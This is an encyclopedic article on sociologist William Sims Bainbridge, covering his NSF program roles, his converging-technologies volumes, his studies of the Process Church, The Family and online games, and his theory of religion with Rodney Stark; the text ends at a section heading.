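# William Sims Bainbridge: career and work, from the sociology of religion to computing at the National Science Foundation

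## Posts and editorial roles, from Harvard to the National Science Foundation and after

William Sims Bainbridge (born October 12, 1940) is an American sociologist. He became known in the 1970s and 1980s for studies of small, unconventional religious groups and for a general theory of religion written with the sociologist Rodney Stark. He then worked for about three decades at the National Science Foundation (NSF), first in sociology and later in computing. The NSF is the US federal agency that funds much of the country's university research outside medicine. He continued his own research alongside the job, writing books on spaceflight, online games, the decline of religion, and "personality capture", the attempt to record a person so fully that a computer might later imitate them. Since 2024 he has published as an independent scholar.

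A few terms from the sociology of religion recur in Bainbridge's work. A new religious movement is a religious group of recent origin, usually small and outside the established traditions of its society. Stark and Bainbridge used the older words "sect" and "cult" more narrowly than most people do. They defined a sect as a group that breaks away from an existing religious body, and a cult as one that brings a religious culture new to its society, whether invented there or imported from abroad. They did not use either word as an insult. Because "cult" is an insult almost everywhere else, many scholars avoid it, but Bainbridge has kept it. In *The Sacred Force of Star Wars Jedi* (2024), he wrote of "audience cults and client cults" in a Cambridge University Press series whose stated purpose is to get beyond "cult stereotypes".

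### Education and teaching, 1971–1992

Bainbridge studied music at first and attended Yale University and Oberlin College before earning a bachelor's degree in sociology from Boston University in 1971, when he was about thirty. He received his doctorate from Harvard University in 1975. His dissertation, on the social movement behind spaceflight, became his first book, and his second was based on fieldwork inside a religious group called the Process Church.

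The University of Washington hired Bainbridge as an assistant professor in 1975 and promoted him to associate professor in 1980. Stark was a colleague in the department, and they developed their joint theory in those years. Bainbridge returned to Harvard as a visiting associate professor from 1982 to 1987, and he and Stark published *The Future of Religion* (1985) and *A Theory of Religion* (1987). He was then a professor of sociology and anthropology at Illinois State University (1987–1990) and at Towson University in Maryland (1990–1992), where he also chaired the department.

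During the second half of this period he also wrote software. *Experiments in Psychology* (1986) came with programs he had coded himself, and *Sociology Laboratory* (1987) and *Survey Research: A Computer-Assisted Introduction* (1989) followed. Emerald's *About the authors* (2008), a set of contributor biographies, credits him with four such textbook-software packages. Few sociologists of religion had done comparable work by 1992, and it influenced where he went next.

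### What a program director does

In 1992 Bainbridge left university teaching to run the NSF's sociology program. The foundation does little research itself. Scholars send it proposals, and a program director (NSF documents also use "program officer") manages the review of proposals in one field.

The National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Information Integration and Informatics (SEIII)*, a 2004 call for proposals, describes the review procedure. The program officer chooses at least three reviewers from outside the foundation who know the field. Applicants may suggest people to ask or avoid. The reviewers judge the project's intellectual merit and broader impacts, and each advises the foundation to support or decline the proposal. The program officer considers this advice, then sends their own recommendation to the head of the division for approval. After that, only an officer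 in a separate grants division can commit money. Applicants receive the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names, and the foundation tries to give them an answer within six months.

A program director therefore has a good deal of influence over a field, by choosing reviewers and making funding recommendations, but does not make the final decision. Not everything Bainbridge's programs funded reflected his own interests. One grant from his time in sociology supported mainstream American research far removed from his work on the Process Church. The National Science Foundation's *Research Awards*, a list from the mid-1990s, names him as program director for the grant, which gave Paula England of the University of Arizona an expected $102,576 to study wages in occupations segregated by sex and race, using a national survey that had followed young workers since 1979. England wanted to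 know whether a job in a well-paying industry raises wages as much when women or Black workers hold most such jobs as when white men do.

In the sociology post, Bainbridge also managed funding for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes whose main funder is the NSF. In a 2024 article with Matthew R. Stevenson in Terasem Movement Transreligion's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, he named that experience as one origin of his own later questionnaires.

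### From sociology to computing

Before he moved into computing at the NSF, Bainbridge had programmed many computer simulations of social theories, as well as software for statistical analysis, according to his biography at the World Religions and Spirituality Project, an online reference work. This experience prepared him to represent the social sciences on the Digital Library Initiative, a federal program of research on large online collections. Such work brought him together with computer scientists, and in 2001, by the same account, he transferred to the NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering.

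Biographies disagree on the year Bainbridge changed directorates. *William Sims Bainbridge*, an author page at the technical publisher InformIT, gives 2000. His term as head of the sociology program had ended in 1999, and he may have spent the interval as staff associate for management and planning in the Division of Social and Economic Sciences, a post listed in an undated note from SUNY Press. The note also mentions a book of his from 1997, so the post cannot be much earlier than that. Most likely, he ran the sociology program until 1999, then held the planning post in the same part of the foundation, and moved to computing in 2000 or 2001.

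His titles after the move are harder to put in order, because NSF programs merge and change their names every few years. According to Emerald, by 2008 he had directed the programs in sociology, human-computer interaction, science and engineering informatics, and artificial intelligence. Google Play's *William Sims Bainbridge* lists him as director of Science and Engineering Information Integration and Informatics, which issued the 2004 call described above. It funded tools that help scientists combine and analyze data from many separate sources, with an expected $14.5 million for 25 to 30 grants in fiscal year 2004.

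It is uncertain when Bainbridge ran informatics. The 2004 call lists James French and Sylvia Spengler as its contacts. The National Science Foundation's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) Staff Listing January 2006* (2006) lists French as in charge of informatics, Edwina Rissland as in charge of artificial intelligence, and Bainbridge as program director for Digital Society and Technologies. The Google Play biography also mentions his 2004 encyclopedia. This evidence suggests that he ran informatics in 2004 or 2005, though a short period between 2006 and 2008 would also fit.

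The National Science Foundation's *Human-Centered Computing (HCC)* records that the foundation combined Digital Society and Technologies, human-computer interaction and universal access into a new program in human-centered computing, which is research on how people and computer systems work together. Bainbridge seems to have joined the program in 2006, a move that changed his title more than his subject. The foundation's *Staff Directory* for September 2008 lists him as one of its four program directors. In 2010 he was also a program director for Social-Computational Systems, for which the foundation wanted computer scientists and social scientists to write proposals together.

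By 2017 Human-Centered Computing had become Cyber-Human Systems, and a National Science Foundation call from that year lists Bainbridge as a point of contact. The National Science Foundation's *Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS)* (2018) also lists him, along with his long-time colleague Ephraim Glinert. The field had grown broad by then. Under the 2018 call, Cyber-Human Systems funded work on robots, wearable sensors, virtual reality, brain-machine interfaces, technology for people with disabilities, and autonomous systems that need human supervision. It was one of three programs that together expected to make 150 to 200 awards a year out of about $100 million. A single large project could receive up to $3 million over five years, roughly thirty times the England grant.

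In 2020 the Cyber-Human Systems program went back to its old name, Human-Centered Computing, as the National Science Foundation's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* (2020) announced. Biographies that use either name are describing the same job. Several call Bainbridge "co-director" because he shared the program with colleagues, but the foundation's staff lists give his title as "program director".

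For part of this period he also taught as an adjunct professor of sociology at George Mason University in Virginia. He continued to publish on religion and games under his own name, with a notice that the views were his and did not necessarily represent those of the NSF or the United States.

### Nanotechnology and converging technologies

His best-known work from his NSF years is a set of reports and handbooks, most of which he edited with Mihail Roco, an engineer who led the foundation's work on nanotechnology. According to Emerald, Bainbridge represented the social and behavioral sciences on five advanced technology initiatives, and later represented computer science on the nanotechnology initiative. Business Expert Press' *William Sims Bainbridge* similarly describes him as representing the social and information sciences in organizing the US government's conferences on converging technologies.

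"Converging technologies" is the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science are merging and that governments should develop them together. Its supporters abbreviate the four fields to NBIC. The central text is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2003), which was based on a workshop that the NSF and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. Roco and Bainbridge edited the volume and wrote its overview.

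The editors argued that because living cells, computer chips and new materials all depend on structures a few billionths of a meter across, scientists who can work at that scale gain a common set of tools and, in time, a common body of theory. They grouped cognitive science with the other three fields because the brain is also a material system that researchers can measure and model. They wanted the federal government to make converging technologies a national research priority, aimed at improving human performance, and they wanted schools and universities to teach the sciences as a unity. The contributors described what might follow within about twenty years: direct connections between brains and machines, wearable devices that keep people informed about their health and surroundings, bodies that resist aging and injury better, and faster ways for groups to communicate and decide. Some chapters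 are sober research agendas, while others are close to science fiction.

The European Commission asked an expert group to consider the same technologies. The group published its response in *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004), which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote as rapporteur. It objected that the Americans had started with what the technologies could do to individual minds and bodies. Nordmann's group held that technologies converge only when people bring them together for some purpose, so a society should choose the purpose first and let the research follow. The group preferred engineering *for* the mind and body, such as better learning environments or medical tools, to engineering *of* the mind and body. It also gave the social sciences and humanities a share in setting the agenda.

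Roco and Bainbridge's 2003 volume already contained part of an answer. It called for attention to ethical, legal and social consequences from the beginning and for the involvement of social scientists, which answers the complaint about who takes part. But it had chosen human performance as the goal before any wider public could discuss it, so it does not answer the complaint about goals. The later books moved some way toward the European position. *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society* (2013) gave much more room to benefits for society as a whole, although it was hardly a direct reply.

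Business Expert Press puts the output of the conferences at eleven edited volumes. Bainbridge co-edited eight books with Roco, including the nanotechnology reports, so the higher figure presumably takes in volumes that other people edited. His main edited works are these:

| Year | Title | Co-editors |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* | Roco |
| 2003 | *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* | Roco |
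| 2004 | *Berkshire Encyclopedia of Human-Computer Interaction* | none |
| 2006 | *Nanotechnology: Societal Implications* (two volumes) | Roco |
| 2006 | *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* | Roco |
| 2006 | *Progress in Convergence* | Roco |
| 2010 | *Online Worlds* | none |
| 2012 | *Leadership in Science and Technology* | none |
| 2013 | *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society* | Roco, Bruce Tonn, George Whitesides |
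| 2016 | *Handbook of Science and Technology Convergence* | Roco |

The Berkshire encyclopedia covers the study of how people use computers, and Bainbridge once directed the NSF program in that field. Some of its contributors were people he knew from survey research. James Witte, who wrote the entry on online questionnaires with Roy Pargas, had worked on the National Geographic Society's large online survey of 1998. Bainbridge had advised on that survey and later used the answers to build his own questionnaires. According to The Portobello Bookshop's *William Sims Bainbridge Author & Editor*, *Online Worlds* came out of a scientific meeting that he organized inside the game *World of Warcraft* in May 2008.

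### Fellowship and awards

Bainbridge's interest in these subjects went beyond his official duties. He was the first Senior Fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a transhumanist group with ambitions in space. These affiliations publicly show his sympathy with the goal of the 2003 volume, which is relevant when reading his work on the prospects of human enhancement.

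Bainbridge's main awards came from sociologists, and two were for his work with Stark. The Society for the Scientific Study of Religion named *The Future of Religion* its outstanding book of the year in 1986, and the Pacific Sociological Association gave *A Theory of Religion* its award for outstanding scholarship in 1993. In 2008 the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies honored him at a ceremony in Boston.

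### After the foundation

Several online biographies still give Bainbridge a federal job. IEET's *Senior Fellows* and ReligionLink's *William Bainbridge*, a directory entry for journalists, both list him as co-director of Human-Centered Computing, but they are out of date. The title page of his *Star Wars* book, which Cambridge published in December 2024, gives his affiliation as "Independent Scholar". In a Terasem journal editorial that same year, Bainbridge and Giulio Prisco wrote that Bainbridge "for three decades served" as an NSF program director.

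Bainbridge's departure can be dated only to between 2018 and 2024. The 2018 call is the last dated NSF document that shows him in post. The 2020 call lists only Glinert as the contact for Human-Centered Computing, and the National Science Foundation's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* (2022) lists Dan Cosley instead. However, the later calls give one contact for each program, whereas the 2018 call gave as many as four, so Bainbridge could have stayed on without being listed. Three decades from 1992 would put his departure in 2022, but "three decades" is a round number.

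Bainbridge now chairs the Editorial Committee of the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. The committee helps the editors, Prisco and Gabriel Rothblatt, decide what to publish and plan special issues. The journal confirmed him as chair as of January 2025. Its publisher, Terasem Movement Transreligion, hopes to preserve human consciousness by technical means and comes close to the definition of a new religious movement given above. Terasem relaunched the journal in 2024 and merged a sister journal on nanotechnology into it.

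The post is not comparable to an editorship at an established sociology journal. In their editorial, Bainbridge and Prisco rejected traditional peer review as often "slow and restrictive" and chose a lighter form, in which outside experts are encouraged to comment, to leave room for new ideas and controversial opinions. An article in the journal has therefore not necessarily passed the review that an academic reader would expect. This applies to the chair's own work too, and Bainbridge wrote or co-wrote three of the five pieces in the relaunch issue. He still contributes, and the December 2025 issue of Terasem Movement Transreligion's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* includes his long article "Revival of Social Intelligence", which has a section on interviewing the dead. No new appointment has come to light for 2026.

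## Fieldwork and history: spaceflight advocates, religious groups and online games

In 1978 Bainbridge wrote that "cult is culture writ small." He meant that a small group with unusual beliefs is a society in miniature, and that one researcher can get to know most of it. In a 2010 interview with Inside Higher Ed, he said he began studying communes and religious movements in the 1960s because he saw them as "valid if risky experiments on new directions for humanity". He thought online games had since taken over that role. His first book was about the spaceflight movement, an experiment that had already succeeded.

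### Spaceflight as a social movement

*The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), which began as Bainbridge's Harvard dissertation, argues that a small movement of enthusiasts pushed governments into building rockets able to leave the Earth. He argued that none of the usual explanations (military need, national rivalry, science and profit) was enough at the start. Several of the main figures had died by the time he wrote, so he reconstructed the movement largely from the historical record.

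In his 2002 essay *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, Bainbridge restated the argument as a sequence. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany first developed the idea of spaceflight, mostly in isolation. Their readers found one another through publications and then formed clubs in Germany, America, Russia and Britain. Next, Wernher von Braun and Sergei Korolev led the movement on a "military detour", winning money from the German and Soviet governments for rockets that could serve as weapons. Finally, the movement became the official space programs. Bainbridge considers this a common path for social movements, in which people act alike without contact, then influence one another informally, then organize, and finally an institution absorbs them and much of the early enthusiasm fades.

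Historians have objected mainly to the third stage. Michael Neufeld, in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), stressed that the German army's ordnance officers were interested in rockets as long-range artillery before they hired von Braun in 1932, and that the army supplied money, secrecy and organization that no club could have provided. Walter McDougall, in *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), made a similar argument about the Soviet Union, which was already committed to directing technology for its own ends. In both accounts, the enthusiasts provided talent for a project that governments had their own reasons to pursue.

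Bainbridge replied that both historians concentrate on later phases, and that the movement was "crucial at the very beginning". He conceded that how long its influence lasted is debatable. This is significant because few people doubt that the clubs came first. The dispute is over whether Germany would have built a large rocket without von Braun's circle, and a single historical case can't settle that.

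After the Apollo program ended, Americans founded new groups to campaign for space. Michaud (1986) wrote a history of them, and one heading in his conclusion is "Is This a Social Movement?" Bainbridge cites Michaud for the finding that the groups achieved no significant breakthroughs. They had enthusiasm and organization, but no government badly wanted what they were offering. Their record is only a rough test, but it suggests that a movement may be necessary for spaceflight but is not sufficient, which is a weaker claim than the one usually associated with the 1976 book.

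Bainbridge was also an advocate of spaceflight, and he hoped his theory of the past would work as a plan. In the 2002 essay he judged each of the ordinary motives for going further into space too weak. Public support had barely grown. According to the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who wanted more spending on space rose from 7.8 percent in 1973 to 10.8 percent in 1998. He concluded that only a new movement, perhaps one close to a religion, could restart progress, and he proposed one himself.

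### Inside the Process Church

For *Satan's Power* (1978), Bainbridge joined in the life of the Process Church of the Final Judgement while studying it. Mary Ann MacLean and Robert de Grimston founded the church in London in 1963. They had met in Scientology, whose practitioners question clients one at a time about painful memories, and they adapted the technique for their own therapy service. The book's title comes from "the Power", the name Bainbridge used in print to disguise the group.

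Bainbridge explained how a therapy practice became a religion through a process he called "social implosion". The first clients told one another intimate things in their sessions and became close friends. As these ties strengthened, their ties to people outside weakened, so fewer outsiders could tell them that an idea was strange. In 1966 the core of the group left London together, first for the Bahamas and then for the coast of Yucatán in Mexico, where members came to believe that they were in touch with divine powers. They eventually taught a theology of four figures, Jehovah, Lucifer, Satan and Christ, each of which also stood for a type of human personality. Members still practised a kind of self-analysis when they worked out which gods they followed. Toti, in *The Proliferation of Post-Modern Religiosity in the Late Sixties*, describes the change as one from psychoanalysis as therapy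 to psychoanalysis as theology. Toti connects it with the counterculture and a wider change in Western religion, whereas Bainbridge attributed it to friendships among a few dozen people.

The two explanations are compatible, but Bainbridge had better evidence for some parts of his than for others. He met the Process in Boston, after the group's move to Mexico, so he depended on documents and members' memories for the years in which the therapy circle became a church. Converts tend to remember their past as leading up to their conversion. He could watch recruitment himself, however. At the weekly "Telepathy Developing Circle", which was open to newcomers, people sat in pairs, and each held something of the other's against their forehead and described the impressions that came. In his *Star Wars* book, Bainbridge recalled concluding that this was directed fantasy. It loosened people's inhibitions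 and began a bond between two strangers, which drew them toward the group in a small-scale version of the implosion.

Accounts conflict on how Bainbridge gained access to the Process and on what terms. The publisher's description of *Lucifer's Power*, a reissue of his book on the group, says he earned the trust of the Boston members and was the only non-member to witness their rituals. In *Bainbridge on bugging of auditing rooms*, a post to an internet newsgroup about Scientology, Newman (1995) wrote that Bainbridge "actually joined" and took part for several years, after observing Scientology in the same way for six months. The critic Erik Davis, in *The Warcraft Civilization* (Techgnosis, 2010), wrote that Bainbridge spent two years in the Process and "infiltrated" Scientology, Transcendental Meditation and the Hare Krishnas.

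These versions are closer than they look, because the Process had outer ranks for people who lived and worked elsewhere as well as an inner body of full-time members, so a person could go through an initiation and still count as an outsider. It is harder to tell what the others knew about his purpose. "Earned the trust" suggests that at least some of them knew he was a researcher, while "infiltrated" suggests that they did not. Neither the publisher nor Davis is a neutral witness to events in Boston, and neither account establishes whether the newcomers sitting opposite him at the telepathy circle knew he was a researcher.

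The book reached several kinds of readers. Cox's review, *Satan's Power* (1979), appeared in a psychiatric journal. Yinger's *Salvation and Witches in a 'Secular' Age* (1980) reviewed the book together with four others, including Roy Wallis's study of Scientology and a popular book that asked whether cults offer "salvation or slavery". Writers on abusive therapy groups later credited Bainbridge with the first analysis of a "psychotherapy cult", though he had not written an exposé. Newman, a critic of Scientology, called the book "largely sympathetic". Sympathy probably helped Bainbridge gain access, but it may also have made him slower to ask how membership harmed people.

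Some biographies say that *Satan's Power* was among the last studies of its kind before new research-ethics rules restricted such work. The dates partly support this. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, the same year the Process split, and universities then set up boards to review research on human subjects. The *Belmont Report* made informed consent a basic principle in 1979, after Bainbridge had done most of his fieldwork.

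Sociologists still joined religious groups, sometimes in secret. Robert Balch and David Taylor entered the UFO group later known as Heaven's Gate in 1975 without revealing that they were researchers. David Van Zandt began studying the Children of God undercover later in the decade, then asked permission to continue. Eileen Barker spent years with the Unification Church, which knew she was studying it. The claim is only partly right, because the rules made secrecy harder to justify but put few limits on open observation. Bainbridge's own later work is evidence against the stronger version of the claim.

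### A survey of the Children of God

For *The Endtime Family* (2002), a study of the Children of God, Bainbridge combined interviews and observation with a large survey, which students of new religions had rarely tried. The group, later called The Family, began in California in 1968 under the preacher David Berg. Its members lived communally, expected the world to end soon and used the Bible to justify their sexual freedom. To find out how much they differed from other people, Bainbridge asked full-time members many questions from the General Social Survey and compared their answers with those of the American public. More than 1,000 members replied, a very large sample for a movement of around 10,000 people at its peak.

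| Answer | The Family | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that God exists | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Sex before the age of 16 is wrong | 18.7% | 68.3% |
| Sex outside marriage by a married person is wrong | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| People in power try to take advantage of others | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| Feels left out of things | 25.3% | 28.3% |

Bainbridge concluded that the group was in considerable tension with the society around it, "yet its members are very similar to nonmembers in many respects". The last two rows support him, and they count against the idea that only alienated people join such groups. But few surveys find gaps between two groups as large as those in the second and third rows. How similar members look to nonmembers depends heavily on which questions one counts, and the differences are on the matters that made the group notorious.

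A survey like this needs the consent of the communal group's leaders, which limits what it can show. Members do not seem to have hidden their opinions, since they freely gave answers that would shock most Americans. A more serious problem is that the people with most reason to condemn The Family had left before Bainbridge's questionnaire arrived. Some of Berg's writings had approved of sexual contact between adults and children. James Chancellor, who interviewed more than 200 members for *Life in the Family* (2000), concluded that such contact was accepted practice in a number of the group's communities in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He also found that comparatively few of the children born in the group in the 1970s had stayed.

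The questions were also mostly about present attitudes, and a member's general view of sex is not evidence of what happened in that person's home twenty years earlier. Bainbridge described his work as "fair-minded and objective", and it is valuable as a portrait of committed members at one moment. But he also wrote at length about persecution by the group's opponents and by governments, and he had no comparable sample of former members. Miriam Williams's memoir *Heaven's Harlots* (1998), which covers fifteen years in the group, gives some idea of what such a sample might have added.

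### Two thousand hours in *World of Warcraft*

In 2007 Bainbridge began research in *World of Warcraft*, an online game where millions of people explored the same fantasy world through characters called avatars. He spent more than 2,300 hours there for *The Warcraft Civilization* (2010), over a year of full-time work. Stingeder, in a German review essay also titled *The Warcraft Civilization*, says he had 22 avatars. They included every race and class (occupation) then in the game, according to Kotaku, and he saved over 22,000 screenshots.

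He had much easier access than in Boston, because anyone who paid the subscription could enter. He told Inside Higher Ed that a typed command stores all text conversation on the researcher's computer. An add-on program listed the characters who were online, and he looked them up in the game's public database and wrote software to extract the facts he wanted. By then he had also spent over 200 hours in each of eleven other virtual worlds. At the NSF, he managed the funding of a $1 million project on another game, *EverQuest II*.

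In the book, Bainbridge explores what the game can teach about real societies. He held that each well-made virtual world contains a theory of how people live together. In *World of Warcraft* two alliances compete for territory and resources, and he related this to how people should live in the future if there can never be enough for everybody. He also studied how players with little reason to trust one another form lasting groups, a question he had brought from the study of religion.

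PopMatters' *The Warcraft Civilization by William Sims Bainbridge* praised the book's "meticulous research". Davis was less convinced by the results. In the Techgnosis review he complained that Bainbridge described the game's invented history as if it were a real place, and told readers almost nothing about who the players are or why the game matters to them. This is a serious criticism of a sociologist. Bainbridge counted avatars very thoroughly, but one player may own a dozen of them, and an avatar's race, class and level reveal little about its owner's age, work or beliefs. When the interviewer from Inside Higher Ed asked about sexism and homophobia among players, Bainbridge replied that such cases were rare and that the people he had met were "remarkably nice". He may well be right, but that is one observer's impression, based mostly on people whose company he had chosen.

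*eGods* (2013) extends the method to the imaginary religions of 41 games. Bainbridge found many gods, a great deal of magic, and a morality that mostly binds players to their own side. He also asked whether such worlds might serve some of the functions of traditional faith as belief declines. His evidence for the religions themselves is good, because designers wrote them down and anyone can visit their temples in the games. His evidence is much weaker on whether players get from them anything like what a believer gets from a church.

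Research in online games raised the old question of consent again. Bainbridge wrote that conversations with other players can "serve as interviews", and that players' seldom revealing who they are helps researchers behave ethically. Pseudonyms protect players from exposure, but using one doesn't mean agreeing to be studied. For his work on *Star Wars*, he joined 28 Facebook groups and quoted members' posts only if they were public. He also stayed out of one church's members-only group because he had not formally joined the church.

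### Is *Star Wars* fandom a "parareligion"?

In the Star Wars films, the Jedi are an order of warrior monks who draw power from the Force, an energy that binds all living things. In *The Sacred Force of Star Wars Jedi* (2024), Bainbridge argued that fans, especially gamers, have turned this fiction into a "parareligion", which he defines as a phenomenon at the boundary of what people traditionally call religion. A parareligion may or may not refer to gods or the supernatural, but it offers general compensators, which are promises or explanations that people accept in place of rewards they cannot have. Bainbridge first used the word in 2004, for the New Age movement, and N. J. Demerath had used it before him.

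For the book, Bainbridge spent 618 hours in *Star Wars Galaxies*, a virtual world that closed in December 2011. He was there for its last week, when players gathered to act out their own deaths. He then spent 1,194 hours in its successor, *The Old Republic*, with twelve avatars. He modeled the four main ones on science-fiction writers and tried to make decisions as each writer would have, a technique he borrowed from group therapy. In July 2023 he counted nearly 8,000 avatars in twelve large guilds, which are long-term teams of players. About 66 percent of the avatars belonged to classes that can use the Force.

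That figure shows that players like the Force, but their reasons could be religious or as simple as liking lightsabers. Bainbridge's own data suggest that being a *Star Wars* fan, which doesn't require religious belief, is at least part of the explanation. In an earlier count, 69 percent of English-speaking avatars belonged to the Force classes, against 54 percent in a community of experienced gamers. He suggested that *Star Wars* fans pick such characters more often than people who simply like games.

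Markus Altena Davidsen, a scholar of religion whom Bainbridge cites at length, distinguishes fandom from religion. He sees fandom as play, in which people knowingly enter the story as make-believe. A "fiction-based religion" begins when people take something from the story, such as the Force, to be real and build a practice around it. He also separates "Jedi Realists", who treat the Jedi path as a way of life, from "Jediists", who want a legally recognized religion. On this view, a small number of Jedi groups may be religious, but most fandom is not.

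Bainbridge answered that "fiction-based" is accurate but may not set these groups apart from other religions, since early societies may also have built their faiths partly on invented stories. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull once told him of an African community whose oldest sacred song turned out to be "Oh My Darling, Clementine". The anecdote is a fair reply to anyone who rejects Jediism because George Lucas made it up. Davidsen's test, however, concerns how people treat a story now, regardless of its origin.

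Other evidence in the book suggests that *Star Wars* has far fewer believers than fans. The largest *Star Wars* group that Bainbridge joined on Facebook had 407,214 members in March 2024. The largest explicitly religious one, the Jedi Church, had 8,923, down from 9,862 in 2016. Of the twenty working Jedi websites that Davidsen had listed in 2017, Bainbridge found only six still active seven years later. In the 2001 census of England and Wales, 390,127 people gave their religion as Jedi, but this followed an email campaign, and Bainbridge admits that nobody knows how many were joking. Kenneth MacKendrick, another scholar he quotes, thinks Jediism is best seen as political or social protest, not as a subculture of fandom.

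Official decisions don't settle whether the Temple of the Jedi Order is a religious group. It registered as a nonprofit in Texas, but Bainbridge points out that the state does not examine whether applicants are religious. The Charity Commission for England and Wales considered the question and refused to register the group in 2016, because it was not satisfied that the Temple existed exclusively to advance religion or to promote moral improvement for the public benefit.

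Bainbridge's case is strongest for the people between these two camps. Some fans mourned the actress Carrie Fisher by writing that she had "become one with the force". Robert Geraci and Nat Recine studied 369 players of *The Old Republic* and found that many thought seriously about their avatars' moral choices and applied them to real-world conflicts. These people do more than watch films, and "parareligion" is a reasonable name for what they do. The word is too loose for the whole fandom, because a definition that does not require belief in the supernatural could cover almost any absorbing hobby that makes life easier to bear. Bainbridge partly concedes this when he writes that only some of the public for the games "may treat the Jedi like a religion". To find out how many do, a researcher would have to ask the players about their beliefs, as Bainbridge had done with The Family.

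## The theory of religion built with Rodney Stark, and its computer simulations

Bainbridge's fieldwork described one group at a time, but with Stark he tried to explain all of these groups, as well as Methodists and Catholics, by the same few rules. In *A Theory of Religion* (1987), Stark and Bainbridge reasoned from simple statements about human nature to claims about churches, sects and whole societies. Equinox Religion Library's *Stausberg/Theories, 9. Stark and Bainbridge* counts seven axioms and 344 propositions that researchers could in principle test. None of the axioms mentions religion. If the reasoning works, religion follows from the way people pursue anything they want, and no special instinct is needed to explain it.

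### From seven axioms to the gods

In plain words, the axioms are:

1. People perceive and act in time, from the past toward the future.
2. They seek what they see as rewards and avoid what they see as costs.
3. Rewards differ in kind, in value and in how general they are.
4. The human mind is a complex but finite system for noticing problems and trying to solve them.
5. Some rewards are in short supply, and some do not exist at all.
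6. Using a reward generally destroys it.
7. In every society, some people and groups have more of the qualities that bring power than others do.

People can get many rewards only from other people, so they exchange with one another. They also need to know how to get what they want. Stark and Bainbridge called such knowledge an "explanation", a statement of how and why someone can obtain a reward and what it will cost. Oliveira and Foina (1999) point out in *A theory of religion*, a Brazilian review of the book, that an explanation takes effort to acquire and so counts as a reward itself.

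Some explanations of how to get a reward are hard to check because they promise it in the distant future or in a place nobody can inspect. When people accept such a promise in place of the reward, they have accepted a compensator. In a 1979 paper, Bainbridge and Stark compared compensators to IOUs whose value the holder must take on faith. A magical cure for headaches is a specific compensator because it stands in for one modest reward, while heaven is the most general because it stands in for an unlimited stream of rewards.

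The theory explains belief in gods through general compensators, which promise rewards such as endless happiness or a purpose for the universe. Nothing in nature can provide these, so anyone who promises them has to assume a power beyond nature that can override physical forces. Stark and Bainbridge therefore defined religious organizations as social enterprises whose main purpose is to create, maintain and exchange general compensators based on the supernatural. A revolutionary party that promises plenty after the revolution also deals in compensators, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't appeal to the supernatural.

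The wish to survive death shows how the steps fit together. People want to go on living (axiom 2), but no one can supply endless life (axiom 5). The mind keeps working on the problem anyway (axiom 4). People may first try an elixir, but it is a poor compensator because those who drink it still die. A promise of life in another world is harder to disprove because nobody can go there to check. Believers give prayer, money and obedience in exchange for this promise, and they trust it more easily when the people around them do too.

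The seventh axiom predicts who will accept which compensators. Rich and powerful people can get the scarce rewards that do exist, such as comfort and status, so they need substitutes for them less. But they can't get immortality either, so they should find a promise of heaven as attractive as anyone else does. This helps explain why religion is not confined to the poor, which would be hard to explain with a simple theory of deprivation.

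The argument is less strict than the numbered propositions make it look. Under the axioms, people are likely to accept some unverifiable promise about death, but they don't have to. Someone could instead conclude that death is final and spend the effort on other rewards.

### The dispute over compensators and exchange

The British sociologists Roy Wallis and Steve Bruce became the theory's most persistent critics. In *The Stark-Bainbridge Theory of Religion* (1995), first published in 1984, they objected that the word "compensator" presumes religion is false. A Christian sees heaven as the reward itself, not as a substitute for something better. Calling it a compensator explains her faith as a response to failure before anyone has shown that she has failed to get anything.

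Stark and Bainbridge defended the word "compensator" by saying that it describes a promise nobody can evaluate but that could still turn out to be true. That answers part of the objection, but they also wrote in the 1987 book that explaining religion without any action by the supernatural means assuming that it is a purely human phenomenon, so they hardly claimed to be neutral. In *Acts of Faith* (2000), Stark and Roger Finke dropped "compensator" because of its unintended negative connotations and wrote about otherworldly rewards instead. The change did not satisfy every critic, and a review of the book in the religious magazine *First Things* credited Stark with energizing the field by being "big and wrong". Bainbridge was still using the old word in 2024. His usage is arguably more candid, since the theory has to distinguish a reward from the promise of one.

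Wallis and Bruce also doubted that exchange can explain commitment. They argued that a person can choose a car by comparing costs and benefits but can't decide to believe in the resurrection that way. Bruce later added that treating faith as a consumer choice would make sense only in a thoroughly secular society, where no religion had much influence on anyone.

The best reply comes from Stark and Bainbridge's own account of recruitment, in which people usually become friends with members first and adopt the beliefs afterwards. In their theory, these friendships and the effort already invested make it hard to leave. The American sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1997 that the theory depends on group solidarity, and that it would be stronger if it dealt openly with the emotions that shared ritual produces. Appealing to social ties preserves the explanation of commitment, but belonging then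 explains more of it than compensators do.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone developed the exchange idea differently and gave a better account of commitment. He replaced the verbal propositions with the formal models that economists use for households and clubs. His best-known argument, from the early 1990s, concerns strict churches and does not depend on whether heaven is a compensator. Rules about dress, diet or free time burden members, but they also drive away half-hearted people who would enjoy a warm congregation without contributing to it. The members who remain give more, so everyone gets more from the group.

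Stark worked with Iannaccone and Finke on a wider "economics of religion", which treats churches as firms competing for customers. Stark and Bainbridge had already argued in their 1987 book that every religion would like a monopoly but can keep one only with the state's help. The newer school claimed that free competition raises religious participation. The claim has not held up well. In 2002 David Voas, Daniel Olson and Alasdair Crockett showed that the usual way of measuring religious variety produces correlations with participation for purely mathematical reasons, so that many of the published findings, for and against the claim, meant little.

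### How cults form

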